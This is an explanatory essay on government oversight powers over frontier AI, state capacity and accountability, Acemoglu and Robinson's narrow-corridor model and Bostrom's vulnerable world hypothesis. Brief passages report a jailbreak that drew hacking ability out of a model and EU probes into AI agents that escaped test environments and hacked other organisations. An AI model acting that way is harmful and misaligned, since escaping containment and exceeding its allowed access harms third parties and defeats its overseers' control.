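# State Power, Public Checks and Accountability in Government Oversight of AI

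## State power, public checks and the new powers over AI

Governments already decide whether new drugs can be sold and new aircraft can fly, and in 2026 several of them began to use comparable powers over artificial intelligence (AI). Oversight power here means a government's power to inspect, test, delay, restrict, block or direct the development or release of AI. It applies mostly to frontier models, the most capable models of their time. This power raises an old political problem, because an agency that can block a dangerous model can also block a safe one whose developer has displeased the government, and outsiders may not be able to tell the two decisions apart.

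On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everybody. Officials sent the order in a private letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of work to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

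There was a safety argument for the order. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with extra guardrails, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government of an apparent way to get Mythos-level hacking ability out of it. But Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to label the company a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down. The AI newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, found it hard to tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to crush a company they disliked. It could not point to any formal test or agreed threshold behind the order, so outsiders have little basis for judging the motive. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

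### Capacity and accountability

The sociologist Michael Mann, in a 1984 essay on the autonomous power of the state, distinguished two things people mean when they call a state strong. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with anybody. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. An emperor might be able to have any courtier executed on a whim, yet not know how many people lived in a distant province, let alone be able to tax them.

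State capacity is close to Mann's infrastructural power, a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory through staff, money, law and information. For AI, this includes, for example, engineers who can test a model, secure computers to run it on, and a law that obliges the developer to hand it over. Countries differ widely in this capacity. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the budget of the American government's AI testing body at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's.

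Societal capacity is the ability of people outside the state to organise and act together, including to resist the state. Unions, newspapers, churches, professional bodies and opposition parties all add to it, and so do companies. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round before the June order. A firm of that size can push back against a ministry, but nobody elected it to speak for the public.

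Accountability, as the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens described it in a 2007 article, has three parts. An official has a duty to explain his conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor; the forum can question him and judge his answers; and he may face consequences. Any of the three can be missing while the others are present. When Lutnick announced on social media that his department had approved Fable 5, he informed the public of the decision. To be accountable for it in Bovens's sense, he would also have to answer questions about the reasons from a committee or a judge, and risk losing the case, the budget or his job if his answers were bad.

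Capacity and accountability are separate scales. Capacity measures what a government can get done, and accountability measures whether anyone can make it answer for what it did. China ranks high on capacity and low on accountability. In May 2020 Wuhan tested nearly ten million residents for Covid-19 in under three weeks, which few states could have managed. The residents could not vote out the officials who ordered the testing, and the courts answered to the same party as those officials. In November 2022 crowds in several cities protested against the Covid controls, and within weeks the government dropped most of them. That looks like an effect of societal capacity, although how much the protests influenced the decision is open to dispute. Even then, no official had to justify the policy before a body that could remove him.

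Giving an AI regulator more money and engineers raises its capacity but does not directly make it more accountable. It may help indirectly, since an official can hardly explain a technical decision that nobody on his staff understands.

### Five kinds of oversight power

Oversight powers run from mild to drastic, and the drastic ones ask officials to know more.

The mildest of these powers is the power to require information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office, the unit of the European Commission that supervises makers of general-purpose models, can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and model reports from them. Its officials can ask about an incident only if they know it happened, which can be hard to find out. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that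 companies were filing the incident reports they owed but that her staff still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), her staff had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their AI agents were doing. Misuse of this power mainly hurts developers, by leaking their trade secrets or wearing down a disfavoured firm with demands. It could also affect customers, because a government can ask for any data that a company keeps. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks.

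To test a model, officials need people who can draw out abilities it does not show in ordinary use, a secure place to keep it, and access from the developer. As of May 2026, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about an earlier Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model without being asked. The Decoder, in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, concluded that EU regulators depended on companies volunteering. The law has since changed, but it is not clear that the shortage of testers has ended. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU build up to at least 160 supervisory staff for these models by 2030, and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified for the work. A government could abuse its testing power to hurt the developer by publishing only the embarrassing results. It could also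 harm the public. If a test finds flaws in widely used software, a security service might keep them for its own use instead of getting them repaired.

Governments can also decide who gets access to a model, a power that falls between testing it and banning it. The Commerce Department let a set of approved organisations use Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted restrictions on Fable 5, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. To choose well, officials must understand the model, what each applicant wants it for, and how well each applicant guards its own systems. Misuse of this power hurts those left off the list, who might include a competitor of a firm friendly with the government, a foreign ally, a university or a newspaper. Because those on the list have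 good reason to keep quiet, this power is probably easier to abuse without protest than an outright ban, which affects everyone.

Before officials block a release or order a model off the market, they need to compare the model with what people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic objected to the June order on these grounds. After reviewing a report that it believed lay behind the order, it maintained that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. An official who cannot check such a claim cannot know whether a block removes any danger. In the EU, *Article 93* also lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Misuse of these powers affects every user of a model at once, and Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If a model is blocked before release, the people who would have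 benefited never find out what they missed, so fewer of them complain.

Limits on development are the strongest power, because they apply before a product exists. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine two forms of these limits under American law. Under approval rules, a company would need consent to train a model, publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or sell access to it, much as makers of aircraft, drugs and reactors need consent at several stages. Under a classification scheme, the government could declare AI research secret, as it does with nuclear weapons research. Mark and Scher expect approval rules to survive a free-speech challenge. They are more doubtful about classification, which courts would treat as a ban on speech in advance and would allow only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. People who want the state to step in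 this early usually worry about control. An opinion article in LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), warned that even AI developers do not know how to control systems smarter than themselves.

To limit development, officials must know where the large training runs are, including those for models that no company plans to sell, and must guess what a model will be able to do before it exists. Misuse of this power hurts researchers first, but it also hurts anyone who wants to hold the regulator to account, because outside experts cannot check officials' claims against secret research.

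A government needs the milder powers to use the drastic ones sensibly. Without good information and its own tests, it has to rely on tips. The June order seems to have started with a tip, Amazon's report, even though American officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

### Where the powers stood at the end of 2026

On paper, the European Union has every power on this scale up to recall. The AI Office began enforcement on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and people inside AI companies can confidentially report violations to it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials describe technical talks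 with companies as their "first tool of choice", and they have acted accordingly so far. The office sent its first formal information requests in late August, including some to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson would confirm only information requests.

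China checks generative AI services before the public can use them. Under interim measures issued in 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies, providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must assess the services' security and file with the authorities. In practice, providers wait for registration before they launch, and the administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values", so one procedure covers both safety and political censorship. The measures do not apply to models that developers never offer to the public in China.

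The United Kingdom has expertise in AI but little legal power over it. Its AI Security Institute, a government research body set up in November 2023, tests models by agreement with developers, and the Financial Times has reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes the two measures he announced, a Cabinet committee on AI chaired by the Prime Minister and a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies to agree under Britain's presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham also passed on a warning from the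 institute, which believes, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

In the United States, an executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to AI models before release and rules out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The June directive showed that officials could stop a model anyway.

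### Four views

Scholars and commentators disagree about how these powers will affect the balance between a state and its public. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty lasts only in a narrow corridor between a state that dominates and one that cannot govern, and that state and society must grow stronger together. Others think governments are still too weak to oversee AI, and worry more about officials who cannot see or stop what a few companies are doing. Sceptics of state power expect the new oversight powers to outgrow their checks, whatever their creators intend. And some argue that AI itself upsets the balance, because a government that can hand the work of its soldiers, clerks and police to machines needs its citizens' cooperation less.

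## The view that state and society must grow stronger together

In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) define liberty as the absence of domination, an idea they take from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A person is free when nobody is in a position to harm her at will. An employee who dares not complain about an abusive boss lacks liberty in this sense even on days when the boss leaves her alone. Governments can dominate people, but so can gangs, husbands and clans, and it usually takes a government to stop them. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore want both a strong state and a public strong enough to control it.

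### Four kinds of state

Acemoglu and Robinson call every state a Leviathan, after the sea monster that Thomas Hobbes used in 1651 as an image of a ruler powerful enough to stop people fighting each other. Hobbes thought it mattered little how such a ruler came to power. Acemoglu and Robinson put great weight on who can control the ruler, and they distinguish four kinds of state.

A Despotic Leviathan is a state that can get things done but gives ordinary people no say in what it does. In 1959 Chinese officials set out to collect 6 million kilos of grain from the Huaidian commune, which harvested 5.955 million. They took the whole harvest, and a third of the commune's people died over the next ten months.

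The Leviathan is absent where there is no state or the state enforces hardly any laws. Many stateless peoples have kept the peace through custom, although Hobbes expected constant violence in such places. But those customs also confine people in what the book calls the cage of norms. Among the Asante, in what is now Ghana, anyone without a protector risked capture by slave traders, so people attached themselves to a chief or an elder and obeyed him. Powerful men then interpreted the customs in their own favour. In much of Africa, a family could hand over a child as security for a debt.

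Some societies keep the state weak on purpose. The Tiv of Nigeria suspected powerful men of witchcraft, and in 1939 a Tiv cult used accusations of witchcraft to strip authority from chiefs whom the British had appointed. The Tiv could use such customs to bring down a rising chief but not to supervise an existing government, so they had reason to stop one from forming. Lebanon is an internationally recognized state, but it is also kept weak. It has held no census since 1932, because each religious community fears what the others would do with a capable state, and its parliament met only twice in 2013.

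The Paper Leviathan combines the faults of the absent and despotic kinds. Its rulers treat citizens as a despot would, but can provide few courts, schools or roads. They make little effort to build a real administration, because doing so might stir people to organise against them. The book traces some of these states to colonial powers that set up modern-looking offices and left local strongmen in charge.

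A Shackled Leviathan is a state that is strong and answers to its people. The United States and Britain are the standard examples, with large exceptions. For example, American officials tolerated and often enforced racial domination in the South for a century after the Civil War.

### Athens from Draco to Cleisthenes

Ancient Athens is the book's main example of how a state acquires shackles. In 621 BCE Draco wrote down the city's first laws. The one that survives, on homicide, left enforcement to the victim's relatives, who could prosecute the killer or unanimously forgive him. A few rich families held the chief offices. Poor men pledged their own bodies as security for loans, and those who could not repay lost their freedom and their place in the citizens' assembly.

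In 594 BCE Solon, a trader and military commander whom both rich and poor trusted, became Archon, or chief magistrate, for a year. He cancelled these debt contracts and banned new ones. He pulled up the markers that obliged tenants to hand over a sixth of their harvest. Any citizen could now go to court on behalf of someone who had been wronged, and a new law against hubris, meaning humiliation and intimidation, protected even slaves. Solon also built up the government. He created a council of 400 to run public business, and he gave state officials a part in homicide cases that had belonged to a local chief. To keep the rich on his side, he reserved the office of Archon for the top two of four income classes.

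Peisistratos later wounded himself, persuaded the citizens that he needed a bodyguard, and used it to seize the city. But Solon's reforms were popular, and Peisistratos kept much of them while adding roads, travelling judges and a coinage. His sons ruled after him, followed by a ruler whom Sparta backed, until a popular uprising brought Cleisthenes to power in 508 BCE.

Cleisthenes taxed resident foreigners, the wealthy and the port. By about 470 BCE, according to Aristotle, some 1,400 men worked for the state at home and abroad, not counting guards. Cleisthenes also replaced the four tribes, which were based on kinship, with ten made up of local districts, and he filled a council of 500 by lot from male citizens over thirty. He also let Athenians vote once a year on whether to banish someone who was becoming too powerful. If at least 6,000 voted and half of them agreed, each scratched a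 name on a piece of pottery, and the man named most often was banished for ten years. They banished only fifteen men this way in 180 years, but one of them was Themistocles, who had beaten the Persian fleet at Salamis.

Acemoglu and Robinson call this pattern the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll who must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. As the Athenian state took on more tasks, citizens demanded more control over it, and having that control made them willing to let the state do more. Women, slaves and foreigners had no share in this control, though slaves did much of the state's clerical work.

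On a graph with society's power along the bottom and the state's power up the side, the narrow corridor is a band running up the middle. A country can fall out of it on either side. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is most likely when state and society stop competing and try to destroy each other, as in Germany's Weimar Republic.

Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that constitutional design alone can protect liberty. In the Epic of Gilgamesh, the gods create a rival, Enkidu, to restrain a tyrannical king, but the two become friends. An auditor chosen by the AI regulator it audits could also become too friendly to restrain it. James Madison and his allies left most basic rights out of the American constitution in 1787, and promised a Bill of Rights because several state conventions would not ratify without one. Acemoglu told MIT News that liberty comes from "the much more messy process of society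 mobilizing".

### A model of the contest

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) expresses the argument mathematically. Its weak, despotic and inclusive states correspond to the absent, despotic and shackled Leviathans, but it has no counterpart to the Paper Leviathan.

The model has two players, an elite that controls the state and a society made up of everyone else. The state's capacity, s, and society's capacity to organise, x, both lie between 0 and 1. At each moment, both players choose how much to invest in their own capacity, which grows by that investment and shrinks by a constant amount, δ. The model includes this decay because tax offices lose staff and protest movements lose members unless someone maintains them.

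Then they fight over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if s ≥ x + σ, where σ is a random number representing luck. The probability density of σ, called h, peaks at zero and falls evenly on both sides, so luck is equally likely to favour either side and is more likely to be small than large.

A little more capacity helps a player only if it turns a narrow defeat into a victory. The chance of that is h(x − s), the height of the curve at the gap between the sides, so the extra capacity is worth the same to both. When the sides are level, a small effort can easily decide the contest. When one is far ahead, extra effort by either side is unlikely to change the result, so neither gains much by trying harder.

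Investment costs more the more a player does at once, and a player whose strength is below a threshold γ faces a penalty equal to its distance from the threshold. Founding a tax administration or a national movement from nothing is harder than enlarging one. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the British excise, for which the government had to train, pay, supervise and post collectors all over the country before the system worked.

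Each player invests up to the point where one more unit costs as much as it is worth. That gives two equations of motion:

dx/dt = max{g(h(x − s) − max{γ − x, 0}), 0} − δ

ds/dt = max{g(h(s − x) − max{γ − s, 0}), 0} − δ

The function g gives the amount of investment worth making for a given value of extra capacity. Both g and γ can differ between the two sides.

The equations have three stable outcomes. In the inclusive one, x and s both reach 1. In the despotic one, x is 0 and s settles between its threshold and 1. In the weak-state one, s is 0 and x settles between its threshold and 1. The despotic state ends with less capacity than the inclusive one because its rulers face no strong rival. Once they win nearly every contest, they invest only enough to maintain the state's current capacity.

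These players care only about the current contest. If players look ahead, the same three outcomes remain possible when they are impatient enough, but only the inclusive one does when they are very patient. Even a crushed society would then rebuild its strength, because it would expect later gains to make up for the effort. Acemoglu and Robinson consider impatience realistic, since ruling families die out and lose wars.

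The name "inclusive" is generous, because the equations describe two well-matched sides, each with an even chance of taking everything. In the basic version, total income is fixed, so the extra effort is wasted. The authors drop that assumption in an appendix, where capacity also makes the country richer. The model includes no official who must explain a decision to somebody who can remove him. The authors do not model democracy formally, but they argue informally that it is most likely to arise where a capable state has to respond to a capable society. The model is therefore better evidence about when the two sides keep investing than about accountability.

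### One new power, two results

As a numerical example, let h(z) = (1 + cos πz)/2, which is 1 when the sides are level and 0 when they are a full point apart. For both sides, the marginal cost of investment is 0.2 plus the amount invested, decay is 0.1, and the threshold is 0.3. Each capacity then changes at the rate max{h − penalty − 0.2, 0} − 0.1. Suppose the state gains a new power worth 0.4 in two cases, one with a poorly organised society (0.2) and one with a better organised society (0.5).

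| Society at start | State at start | h | Society's first rate of change | State's first rate of change | Society at end | State at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | +0.39 | +0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.21 | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.70 | +0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.65 | +0.35 | +0.35 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, society is below its threshold and incurs a penalty of 0.1, but the contest is close enough to make investing worthwhile. Society's rate is 0.79 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.39. It soon passes the threshold, and both state and society rise to 1.

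In the second row the gap is 0.7 and extra capacity is worth only 0.21. Society's first unit would cost 0.3, so society invests nothing and its capacity decays to zero. The elite invests almost nothing either, and the state has fallen to about 0.70 by the time society reaches zero. The state keeps weakening until extra capacity is worth 0.3, the marginal cost of offsetting decay. This happens at s ≈ 0.63, where cos πs = −0.4, and the elite then wins about 96% of contests. In the first row, without the new power, the state reached 1, so the new power leaves it weaker in the long run.

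With society at 0.5, the same addition slows both sides down at first but does not change the outcome. The effect of a new power therefore depends on how well organised people already are, and also on the size of the power. For a society at 0.2, the tipping point is a state at roughly 0.71, so an addition of 0.1 would have done no lasting harm. If a change that adds 0.4 to the state also raises society from 0.2 to 0.35, both climb to 1. A law that lets officials block AI models and also gives outsiders the test results and a right to sue would be such a change. Nobody can measure a real country's societal capacity to two decimal places, so the example illustrates a mechanism and cannot be used to tell which side of the tipping point any country is on.

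Acemoglu and Robinson exclude the case in which both sides have exactly the same marginal cost at the level of investment that offsets decay. With equal costs, there is a short line of points, all with a gap of 0.63, where neither side's strength changes. A small difference in costs removes this line and hardly affects the example. If the elite's marginal cost is 0.21 plus investment instead of 0.2 plus investment, every row ends in the same place except that the despotic state settles at 0.62. Acemoglu and Robinson also use identical costs in the simulation behind one of their diagrams.

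### Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro

The model implies that countries with similar pasts can end up very different. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with three European cases. They consider Prussia and Switzerland alike in their institutions, and Switzerland and Montenegro alike in their mountains, herding and clans. In their account, all three faced war but differed in how strong the state was to begin with.

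In 1291 men from the Swiss cantons of Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden swore to defend one another and to accept no judge who had bought his office or came from outside. The cantons already governed themselves through assemblies. Attacks by the Habsburgs, whom they defeated in 1315 and 1386, pushed them and their neighbours into a wider confederation, so war led them to build up a common government that they themselves oversaw.

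Frederick William became ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia in 1640, during the Thirty Years War, which may have killed half of Brandenburg's people. He wanted an army, and to fund it he had to negotiate taxes with the Estates, the assemblies in which the nobles sat. In 1653 they granted him 530,000 thalers over six years and let his own officials collect the money, in return for the nobles' exemption from tax. He began building a bureaucracy with these officials and was soon taxing without the Estates' consent. By 1659 he had intimidated or arrested their leading members, and the rest confined themselves to local business. The nobles had given up a public check on the ruler for a private benefit, much as a favoured company today might settle for quick approval of its own AI models.

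In Montenegro the clans fought the Ottomans for generations without forming a state. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted, and in 1860 a member of one of those clans killed him.

These stories fit the model well, but they are a weak test of it. Nobody measured the starting positions, and the paper calls it "plausible" that Prussia began in or near the range that leads to an inclusive state, a judgment made with knowledge of the outcome. The comparison is also meant to support a more surprising claim, that Switzerland ended with more state capacity than Prussia, but the evidence for this is thin. Prussian taxes came to about 5 percent of national income in 1860. The Swiss central government took about 1.8 percent, and the paper puts the total at about 10 percent by adding an estimate for cantonal and municipal taxes. It found no figures for those taxes from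 the period, so it extrapolates from data for 1965 and 2018. Even if 10 percent is right, taxation is only one kind of capacity, and Prussia had the military capacity to defeat Austria in 1866 and to lead the German armies that defeated France in 1870 and 1871.

In the book, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the Chinese state has less capacity than the American or Scandinavian ones. The government has banned illegal school fees five times since 2005, and parents still pay them. In 2007 Li Keqiang, later premier, called the country's growth statistics "man-made." But a state that could carry out the mass testing in Wuhan hardly seems weak. These observations are easier to reconcile if there are different kinds of capacity. A despotic state can order people to queue for a test, but it has trouble getting the truth out of officials and citizens who fear it. Overseeing AI relies heavily on the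 ability to get truthful information, because regulators depend on engineers to report what went wrong.

### Placing countries on the map

The book includes a diagram of the corridor but does not plot any country's history on it. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, used four AI models to do this for twelve countries, at a total cost of about $15. For each decade, a model first listed the events and trends that had strengthened or weakened the state and society. It then scored both from 0 to 10 on a fixed scale, and it could see its own earlier scores. The British, French and American series start in 1789, and all twelve run to 2020.

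On average, the models placed Britain, France, the United States and India inside the corridor and China and Iran on the despotic side. Chile left the corridor with the coup of 1973 and returned after 1990. Congo, Lebanon and Somalia had weak states either throughout or by the end. Songhori had expected Zambia to be a Paper Leviathan, but the models put it in the corridor because of its peaceful changes of government since 1991.

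Songhori compared the scores with those of V-Dem, a project in which country experts rate political institutions. The scores for society agree fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.89 for China and 0.87 for France, though the agreement is weaker for changes from decade to decade. For the state, the decade-to-decade correlations are near zero in most countries, partly because V-Dem measures control over territory, which hardly varies once a state is established. Agreement among the four models on changes in state power is 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For changes in society's power, the paper gives 0.70 in one place and 0.66 in another. Agreement on the Indian state is only 0.16.

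Songhori warns that the models were almost certainly trained on V-Dem's data, so a match may be mere recall. The problem is worse with *The Narrow Corridor*, because the scoring instructions name the book and ask the model to place the country in its diagram. In the only worked example Songhori prints, on Britain in the 1830s, the model's list of events includes the remark that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as a case of movement within the corridor. When such a model puts Britain in the corridor, it may be doing little more than repeating the book. The exercise also does not settle the dispute about capacity. Iran's state scores above 8 after the 1979 revolution, and Songhori's reference model gives democratic India 8.5.

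### Does a strong state have to come first?

Another tradition holds that balance between state and society can wait. Samuel Huntington, in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), argued that disorder results when people enter politics faster than parties and governments can absorb them, so effective authority has to come before mass participation. Francis Fukuyama has made a related argument about bureaucracy. Prussia built a professional civil service before most men could vote, and kept it. The United States gave the vote to most white men before it had such a service, and its politicians spent much of the nineteenth century handing out government jobs to supporters.

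Acemoglu and Robinson reply that a state strong enough to govern without anyone's consent tends to stay that way, and that its capacity and democracy then stop developing. They cite work by the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse on Europe after communism. Capable states emerged in Hungary and Poland, where parties competed, but not in the Czech Republic or Slovakia, where one party dominated.

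South Korea and Taiwan are harder to explain on this view. Both built powerful states under authoritarian rule, became democracies from the late 1980s, and now have a strong state and a strong society. In the model, a despotic state stays despotic unless an outside change strengthens society or weakens the elite. Industrial growth may have done this by creating large numbers of workers and students who could organise. That is a reasonable account of South Korea in 1987, but it implies that a strong state can come first if it then produces the people who will challenge it. The model also predicts that despotism becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts, which would make China a less hopeful case than South Korea was.

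The political scientists Sebastián Mazzuca and Gerardo Munck also reject a fixed sequence, but on different grounds. In *A Middle-Quality Institutional Trap* (2020) they argue that states can make democracy and democracy can make states, so the order matters less than whether each improves the other. This is close to the Red Queen, but they find that in Latin America the two hold each other back. Weak states keep democracy flawed, flawed democracy keeps states weak, and the arrangement is stable. The formal model has no such outcome, because two evenly matched sides that have passed their thresholds always reach their maximum strength. Songhori's reference scores for Colombia, 6.4 for society and 5.7 for the state after two centuries of independence, look much more like Mazzuca and Munck's trap. Acemoglu and Robinson do not discuss Mazzuca and Munck's work in the 2022 article. The closest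 idea in their book is the Paper Leviathan, but it describes rulers who are afraid to build a stronger state, whereas the trap can hold even in a country with competitive elections.

For AI, the question is whether governments should set up a capable regulator now and add controls on it later. A follower of Huntington would say yes, because the public cannot hold an agency to account for decisions the agency is not competent to make. The Prussian and American cases suggest that people have the most leverage while the state still needs their consent. The Estates could have demanded control over the collectors in 1653, but by 1659 it was too late. The American conventions made their demand before ratifying, and got the Bill of Rights.

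### Objections to the book

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, praises the scholarship but complains that Acemoglu and Robinson are content with an ever bigger state as long as somebody restrains it. She also thinks they confuse necessary conditions with sufficient ones and neglect ideas, which in her view made the modern world. The two sides do disagree about the size of the state. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in the book that inequality, joblessness and security threats require a state that does more, but that it should do more only if people find new ways to keep it shackled. McCloskey's point about necessary and sufficient conditions is a fair criticism of their model, in which balance alone is enough to produce a strong state and a strong society. In the book they are more careful, and allow that leaders and coalitions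 can change a country's course.

The economist Avinash Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, admires the range of examples in Acemoglu and Robinson's book but wants them to address the cases that count against their argument. He also wants them to distinguish the groups within "state" and "society", since neither is a single actor. In an argument over whether to block an AI model, for instance, "society" includes people who fear the model, people who use it at work, and the company that sells it. Acemoglu and Robinson had already conceded much of this. They describe ignoring conflicts within society as "a huge simplification", and devote a chapter to India, where they argue that caste has divided people too deeply for them to hold the state to account.

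They also say, however, that such conflicts are in a sense part of how they define strength and weakness. This makes the theory hard to disprove, because if a public fails to restrain its government, one can always conclude that it must have been weak or divided. Most histories will also fit a model that is flexible enough. Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty*, a sympathetic review, describes this model as simple but flexible and notes that the evidence for it consists of narrative histories.

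The 2022 article makes testable predictions. One is that if two countries with equally organised societies gain the same new state power, the country whose state was already stronger is more likely to turn despotic. Testing this would require measuring how organised each society was before the state gained the power, without relying on what happened afterwards.

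## The view that governments are still too weak to oversee AI

Some writers on AI worry mostly that countries will leave Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor on the side where the state is too weak. They fear that a government will learn of a dangerous model too late, or understand it too poorly, to respond usefully. A frightened public might then accept much harsher powers than an earlier response would have needed.

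### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general version of the argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, for inventions that do good, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back in the urn.

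A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have kept quiet, but others would have had the same idea. Washington could have closed the physics departments, but students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Officials could not have explained the ban without spreading the secret, so they could hardly have been accountable for it in Bovens's sense. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, the police would have used raids and paid informers to hunt for glass and batteries after a few cities had burned.

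Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary, so that many act in their own interest and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

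Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which this could happen. In Type-1, destruction is so easy, as with a home-made bomb, that a few malicious people are enough. The fear that AI models will teach novices to make biological weapons is something like this. In Type-2a, powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. His main example is a Cold War in which the superpower that struck first would escape retaliation, but he adds that a race to build superintelligent AI could force the leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. In Type-2b, very many people each do a little damage, as with carbon emissions if the climate were several times more sensitive than it is. Type-0 is an unforeseen accident. In 1954, for example, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15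 because they had misjudged one isotope of lithium. The Manhattan Project's scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and were lucky not to have made a similar mistake.

Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development everywhere would be close to a catastrophe in itself, although he favours slowing dangerous research relative to protective research. He also thinks that changing people's motives would barely help against Type-1 dangers. Suppose nobody knows how many malicious people it would take to cause devastation, and every power of ten is equally likely. Halving the number of such people then prevents devastation only if the number required lies between half the current number and the current number. That range is 0.3 of a power of ten, so halving lowers the chance of devastation by about 10 percentage points if the uncertainty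 covers three powers of ten, and by about 5 if it covers six. This fits his rough figure of 5 or 10 percent.

That leaves preventive policing that can intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. Type-1 dangers require policing, and Type-2a dangers require global governance. Some dangers require both, since a single country that refused to police a deadly biological technology could expose everyone else.

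Bostrom illustrates the policing with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag round the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and passes suspicious scenes to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone. He estimates that watching everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

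### What he concedes

Bostrom grants that such powers could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who knew they were being recorded might become guarded and bland. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. Stronger control at home could also make wars worse, because the bloodiest ones have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people.

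He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. He treats the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and considers the strength of that reason roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He deliberately says little about the reasons against, which he considers well known. Anyone who cites the paper as a case for mass surveillance is therefore leaving out the reasons against it.

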